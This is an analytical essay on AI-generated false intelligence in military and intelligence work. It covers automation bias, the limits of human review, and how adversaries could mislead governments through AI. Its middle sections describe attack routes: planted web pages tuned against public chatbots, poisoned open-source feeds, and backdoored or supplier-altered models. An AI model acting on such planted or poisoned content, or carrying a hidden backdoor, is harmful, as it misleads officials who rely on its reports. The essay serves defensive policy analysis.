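Suppose a report takes four hours to write by hand and ten minutes with AI, and contains 40 facts that take eight minutes each to check. Checking them all takes more than five hours, so writing the report by hand would be faster. AI saves time only if the analyst checks fewer than about 72% of the facts. An analyst who checks a random half still saves over an hour, but has a 50% chance of missing any given error.

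However, some facts matter more than others. The report on the Chinese ship would have been worthless without its claim about the cargo, and checking that claim first would have taken little effort. The engineers' objection is stronger for threat databases and simulations, where thousands of small numbers affect the result and no single one looks decisive.

### Trusting the machine and trusting the format

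Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Its two forms are following a wrong recommendation and overlooking something because it was missing from the output.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task in a laboratory, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, even though other instruments that were always right contradicted it. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced both missed events and wrong instructions followed.

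*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If that holds for military staff, the riskiest time is shortly after an organization hands out a new tool with a short training course, which is roughly what giving AI to three million people involves.

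This result may not hold for trained analysts, because the participants came from the general public and the students in the earlier study were not pilots. Analysts might do better because scepticism is part of their job, or worse because they work under deadlines and have seen the tool give correct answers for weeks. Neither experiment tested text written by a language model. A chatbot can explain its answer, which a warning light cannot, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong answer considerably more persuasive.

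The Chinese ship case only partly fits automation bias. The analyst seems to have trusted the chatbot too much, but the commanders apparently didn't know they were relying on a chatbot, so they can hardly have been deferring to a machine. They trusted the format of the information and the analyst who they assumed had done the work. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them unless the chatbot's output had been labelled.

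### What an analyst owes the reader

Intelligence services had rules for handling doubtful information long before chatbots. The main US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for finished intelligence, and a companion directive on sourcing. A report from a military command may follow other rules, but these are a good guide to what a careful reader needs. The table compares four of their requirements with what a chatbot normally supplies.

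| What the standard requires | What a chatbot normally supplies |
|---|---|
| A description of how good and credible the sources are | Links or citations, if any, with little about reliability |
| An explained degree of uncertainty | A flat statement, or a confidence figure that may be badly calibrated |
| A clear line between information and the analyst's judgment | Both in the same fluent paragraph |
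| An analysis of alternatives | One answer, unless the user asks for others |

An analyst can instruct a current chatbot to list its sources, separate fact from inference and offer three other explanations for an odd entry on a manifest. But the chatbot will produce all these parts of a good report whether or not the analysis behind them is good. Its descriptions of sources can also be false. Fan and colleagues checked answers written with web search and found that many of the errors were misreports of real sources.

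The directive's language for uncertainty raises a similar problem. It defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%, and it treats confidence in the evidence separately. A model can write "very likely", but the phrase is useful only if the model is well calibrated.

An alarming answer also deserves more doubt than a dull one, because when real threats are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot always recognizes them but also reports them wrongly on 1 harmless ship in 1,000. Across 10,000 ships, it would raise about 11 alarms, and only one would be real. Ships that already look suspicious are more likely to carry such components, but the analyst needs to know that likelihood to interpret the answer.

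The traditional remedy is independent confirmation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime's research institute, who calls for continuing to check information against multiple sources. The outlet has an interest in the story, but the advice is sound. However, it has become harder to tell whether sources are separate. A second chatbot is a poor check on the first, since Kelly and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to fail on the same tasks. A second report is no better if its writer used the same chatbot on the same intercept. Unless both writers disclose how they produced their reports, a commander will mistake the reports for independent sources.

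### Whether a reviewer would notice

The stopped boarding shows that human review can catch a fluent but false report, though it may do so with little time to spare. Nobody outside the government knows how many false reports reviewers have caught or missed, so this one case can't be used to estimate how often review works.

Adding reviewers helps less when they all miss the same errors. If three people each have a 50% chance of catching an error, and they check independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. But suppose a careful reader can spot half of all errors because they contradict something else in the report, while the other half can be found only by checking the raw intelligence. Three reviewers who read only the report will then catch 50% of errors between them, no more than one would alone, because they all catch the same ones. Language models presumably make this worse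 because they are good at writing internally consistent text. One reviewer who checks the raw intelligence is therefore more useful than several who read only the report.

Time pressure makes analysts less likely to check a source document such as a manifest. They are under growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster, according to TechSpot's account of CNN's story, and there may be few experienced people to check their work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder reports that he also called targeting a moribund career field. It had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

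Under these conditions, reviewers who only read a polished document will probably miss many errors. If they check it against the evidence, they will probably catch most of the errors that the evidence contradicts. An organization can speed up this check by labeling any claim that came from a model and attaching the prompt and the passages the model used. It can also refuse to plan an operation on a decisive claim until someone who didn't write the report has read those passages. Detection software might help direct that person's attention, but not replace it.

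These measures add minutes or hours, which some decisions don't allow. Nuclear decisions are the most extreme case. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of a crisis. It urges nuclear-armed states to examine conventional platforms and sensors as well as the nuclear command system. A report about a cargo ship would normally come from outside that system, so a promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons doesn't cover it, even though that person might read the report.

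## What an adversary would need to mislead a government through its AI

No adversary is known to have contributed to the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo that Lillis and Cohen uncovered. To cause a similar mistake deliberately, an adversary would have to induce it on the right subject at the right time, and officials would have to believe it. Defence and intelligence officials have warned about this since about 2023. Before that, they worried separately about models that make things up and adversaries who tamper with AI.

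### Where the concern came from

Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, told a conference in 2019 that many AI techniques "were built without intelligent adversaries in mind". *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reports his examples of what an enemy might do, such as making an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus or interfering with a system's training so that it learns the wrong lesson. Matheny said that less than 1% of AI research money went towards such weaknesses.

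Hallucination was first discussed as an ordinary defect. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT* (2023), Jack Shanahan called it "a showstopper for intelligence". ChatGPT had wrongly told him that he was a fighter pilot, and a newer version said he had two children who don't exist. He did not suggest that anyone had caused these errors. A few months later, RAND's *ChatGPT Is Creating New Risks for National Security* (2023) discussed adversaries, but mainly as people who would use AI to write convincing propaganda for human readers.

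IARPA raised both concerns in a request for information in the summer of 2023. It described language models as showing "erroneous and potentially harmful behavior, posing threats to the end-users", who here would be intelligence analysts. The agency wanted ways to classify and reduce these threats for both white-box and black-box models, according to Nextgov's *IARPA grapples with threats posed by generative AI* (2023). Tim McKinnon, who ran the resulting programme, called the models "vulnerable to hostile applications" in IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023).

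The clearest early statement of the idea is in *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (Adam C and Carter, 2024), which lists "tricking LLMs into providing erroneous or malicious results" among its main concerns. The paper adds that naive trust in a model could expose intelligence analysis to "substantial misinformation". Adam C was chief data scientist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

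Some often-quoted warnings about attacks on language models concern forbidden answers rather than false ones. Alvaro Velasquez of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2023 that language models are "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend". The Washington Times (2023) reported that his evidence was that researchers had got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) still listed hallucination and adversarial attack as separate risks.

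### Five things that have to go right

To mislead a government this way, an attacker has to reach the system, cause an error that serves his purpose, have someone believe it, have someone act on it, and escape detection until they do. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of success is

$$P = p_{\text{reach}}\;p_{\text{error}}\;p_{\text{belief}}\;p_{\text{action}}\;p_{\text{undetected}}.$$

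Published attack success rates mostly measure $p_{\text{error}}$ alone. If every step has a 50% chance, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. Raising $p_{\text{error}}$ to 97%, the rate that Zou and colleagues achieved with five planted texts per question, only increases that to about 6%.

A 6% success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an adversary can often make many attempts. Twenty independent attempts would give a 71% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because if the agency discovers one, it will probably look for others and trust its model less.

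An attacker with a less specific goal can skip most of these steps. If he only wants officials to stop trusting a useful system, getting caught may even help him.

### An analyst with a public chatbot

Outsiders can most easily influence an analyst who uses an ordinary chatbot with web search, because anyone can publish a page that the chatbot might find. The attacker can also ask the same chatbot the question the analyst is likely to ask, then revise the page until the answer suits him. Results vary between sessions and users, but he still learns far more this way than he would about a secret system.

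Fair evidence supports the error step. Planted pages misled most of the search agents that Chen and colleagues tested, and the Pravda network has gotten commercial chatbots to cite its pages. Analysts are also more likely than most users to ask about obscure subjects, on which models are easiest to mislead.

Whether people will believe the AI's output is harder to predict. Himabindu Lakkaraju told Communications of the ACM that "you don't see anything beyond what the system shows you". Many chatbots show links, but people have to open them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results.

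The attack becomes weaker after that. A claim from the open web should carry little weight against secret sources, and somebody has to put it into a report before a commander will see it. The planted page is also public, so journalists, researchers and the chatbot's developer can find it, which is how the Pravda network became well known. An attacker could reduce this risk by publishing shortly before he needs the answer, if he can get a search engine to index the page in time.

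### A classified system that reads open sources

Outsiders can still write some of the text given to a model that is disconnected from the internet, even though they can't type questions into it. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) points out that military planners increasingly depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations. He expects AI-generated fakes to flood these sources, so that military systems "risk making recommendations based on synthetic realities".

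The plausible route is again to plant a document, this time in a feed of open-source material. The attacker can't see the collection, but Zou and colleagues' attack didn't require seeing it. The attacker may also be able to test the attack beforehand. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries don't need to breach the Pentagon's systems because they can study the public models those systems are built on.

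A rehearsal on the public model would be imperfect because the government's copy may have different instructions, extra training and secret documents that contradict the planted one. The attacker may never learn whether his document entered the collection. But officials might believe a false answer more readily if it came from a classified system, particularly one that mixes open and secret sources in the same paragraph.

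A state can also lie through secret channels, for example by staging radio traffic for the other side to intercept. The model would then faithfully summarize a deception aimed at its sources. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, DARPA's Nathaniel Bastian argues more broadly that testers have concentrated too much on the model, when sensors, data links and the surroundings are also weak points.

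Jennifer Swanson, a US Army official, asks "How do you know that your data has not been poisoned?" in iHLS's *AI Could Be Poisoned in Wartime, and the Pentagon Is Worried*. Pentagon officials suggest training models on verified military data inside a secure network. This should help against poisoned training text, but not against a false news report that the model reads a year later.

No public evidence shows that anyone has misled a classified model in this way. Krohley says the danger is already here, but his evidence concerns Chinese influence operations aimed at people online, not a military model that accepted a falsehood.

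### A model from someone else

An outsider would struggle to alter the model itself, but its maker can do so at will. The possible attackers are therefore a hostile supplier, an insider, a state that pressures a domestic company, or an intruder who tampers with the model file or the server. PoisonGPT, the fact editing by Han and colleagues, and Eclypsium's attack on a running server are evidence that this route is technically feasible, though all three were demonstrations.

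The attacker's main difficulty is timing, because he has to choose the falsehood, or the trigger that activates it, before the model is released. In a crisis two years later, the question that matters may be about a ship that hasn't been built yet. A general bias, such as a habit of playing down one country's military activity, would be easier to plant, but testers could find it by asking other companies' models the same questions and comparing the answers.

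An underrated advantage of foreign open-weight models is that the developer can't change an agency's copy from abroad once the agency has downloaded and tested it. A domestic company that serves its model over a network, or sends regular updates, can change the answers at any time. The foreign model could still contain a backdoor, but the supplier's nationality is only one part of the risk.

### Forged letters and double agents

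Governments deceived each other long before they had AI. In 1943 British intelligence left a corpse carrying forged letters off the coast of Spain to persuade Germany that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. Juan Pujol, a double agent known as Garbo, mixed plenty of true information into the reports he sent Germany from a network of invented informants. These reports supported each other, much like the apparently independent web pages that Chen and colleagues used effectively.

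The British could check whether these tricks were working by reading decrypted German messages. Someone who plants a web page may be able to see what a public chatbot answers, but he can't see whether the right official asked the question or believed the reply. Garbo could also adjust his story when his handlers became curious. If an analyst asks a chatbot a follow-up question, the model supplies the details itself, and they may contradict the attacker's story.

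In return, AI offers scale, because one page can affect every user who asks about its subject, in many languages. Nobody has to risk an agent's life. A chatbot also removes clues that would give a forgery away, such as an odd letterhead or a clumsy phrase. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted by Washington Technology, says that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is", and intelligence officers need those signals to judge a source.

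Deniability may be the biggest change from older methods such as forgery. An agency that discovers a forged letter knows that somebody forged it, but a false answer from a chatbot looks like another hallucination. An agency used to hallucinations may correct the answer without asking where it came from. The retrieved documents or the model's weights may still contain the evidence, but only if the agency kept them.

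### How much it matters

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis makes it possible to corrupt data as a military strategy. It points out that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target US bases. The United States could therefore use this strategy as well as be targeted by it. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, recommends that the United States secretly poison its adversaries' data. This shows that some people expect such operations to work, but it isn't evidence that they do.

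Others think ordinary error matters more than tampering. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to any use of language models for targeting because they fabricate so much. She says their accuracy is "often" 50%, but that figure means little unless we know the task. Judging by its title, the Washington Technology article is about the risk that people's own judgement will get worse. Both concerns are compatible with a risk of tampering, and the AI Now Institute also warns that adversaries could compromise military models.

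For everyday reporting, the second group is probably right. Models often produce false statements without help, and a state that wants to deceive an official can still send a forged document or spread a rumour, neither of which depends on search results. Misleading the model is more worthwhile when an adversary needs one particular falsehood to go uncorrected for a few days, for instance while it prepares an attack. Even then, the adversary would be reckless to rely on a chatbot alone. Planted pages seem more useful as support for a deception that also reaches people by other routes, because an analyst who asks the model for a second opinion would then find agreement.

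No government has publicly confirmed that a state operation caused one of the government's own models to err. The Pravda network is the closest known case, but the audits of it tested public chatbots, not government ones. According to DARPA's research programme description, *SABER*, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a government that discovered one would have good reasons to keep it secret, and many agencies may not store the records needed to recognize one.

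### Testing and guidance

US policy has moved from caution to speed. Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (2024) reports that the Navy's chief information officer warned of security weaknesses in commercial models in June 2023, and that the Space Force paused its use of generative AI that September. In November 2023, then-Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said most commercial language-model systems weren't mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by law. An article in War on the Rocks welcomes much of this but questions whether the department can evaluate systems before it deploys them. CFR's *DoD's AI Balancing Act* recommends an independent technical team inside the department to check vendors' claims.

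The SABER research programme is meant to supply some of the missing evidence. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that a "red team" will attack military AI under realistic conditions, because most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The exercises involve unmanned ground vehicles and then drones. They could show that attacks still work despite mud, bad weather and poor data links, which would be valuable, but they would reveal little about attacks on an analyst's chatbot.

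The other programme, BENGAL, addresses the problem more directly. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026, with Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, two other universities and IBM developing the technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory helping to test it. Its research areas include detecting hallucinations and getting reliable information from poisoned or biased sources. Proposals were due in February 2024, and if the work runs to schedule, the final results will arrive around 2028, years after the tools they are meant to protect.

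Guidance has come faster, though much of it is voluntary. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives agencies a common vocabulary for attacks. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes, but neither measure shows whether a document was true in the first place.

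Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gives the model instructions, may "simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". It advises organizations to design systems whose worst outcome they could tolerate. The Record reported that the agency has also warned about data poisoning.

Most of this advice concerns the first two steps of the chain, reaching the system and causing an error. A 2024 study by CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, dealt instead with whether decision-makers believe the system's output. It examined, for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, how to present AI-derived intelligence to senior decision-makers so that they can judge its reliability. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly recommends training commanders and operators as well as making the models more secure.

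### The dispute over Anthropic

In 2026 a US court considered whether an American developer could itself be a security risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

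The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The argument has some technical merit, because a company that trains a model and supplies its updates could make it give false answers, and the customer might not notice. But the same is true of every company that supplies a closed model, including whichever one replaces Anthropic. The dispute also began over what the military could use Claude for, not over false answers. A supplier that openly refuses certain uses behaves very differently from one that secretly corrupts its product, even if both have the same technical power.

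But a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.
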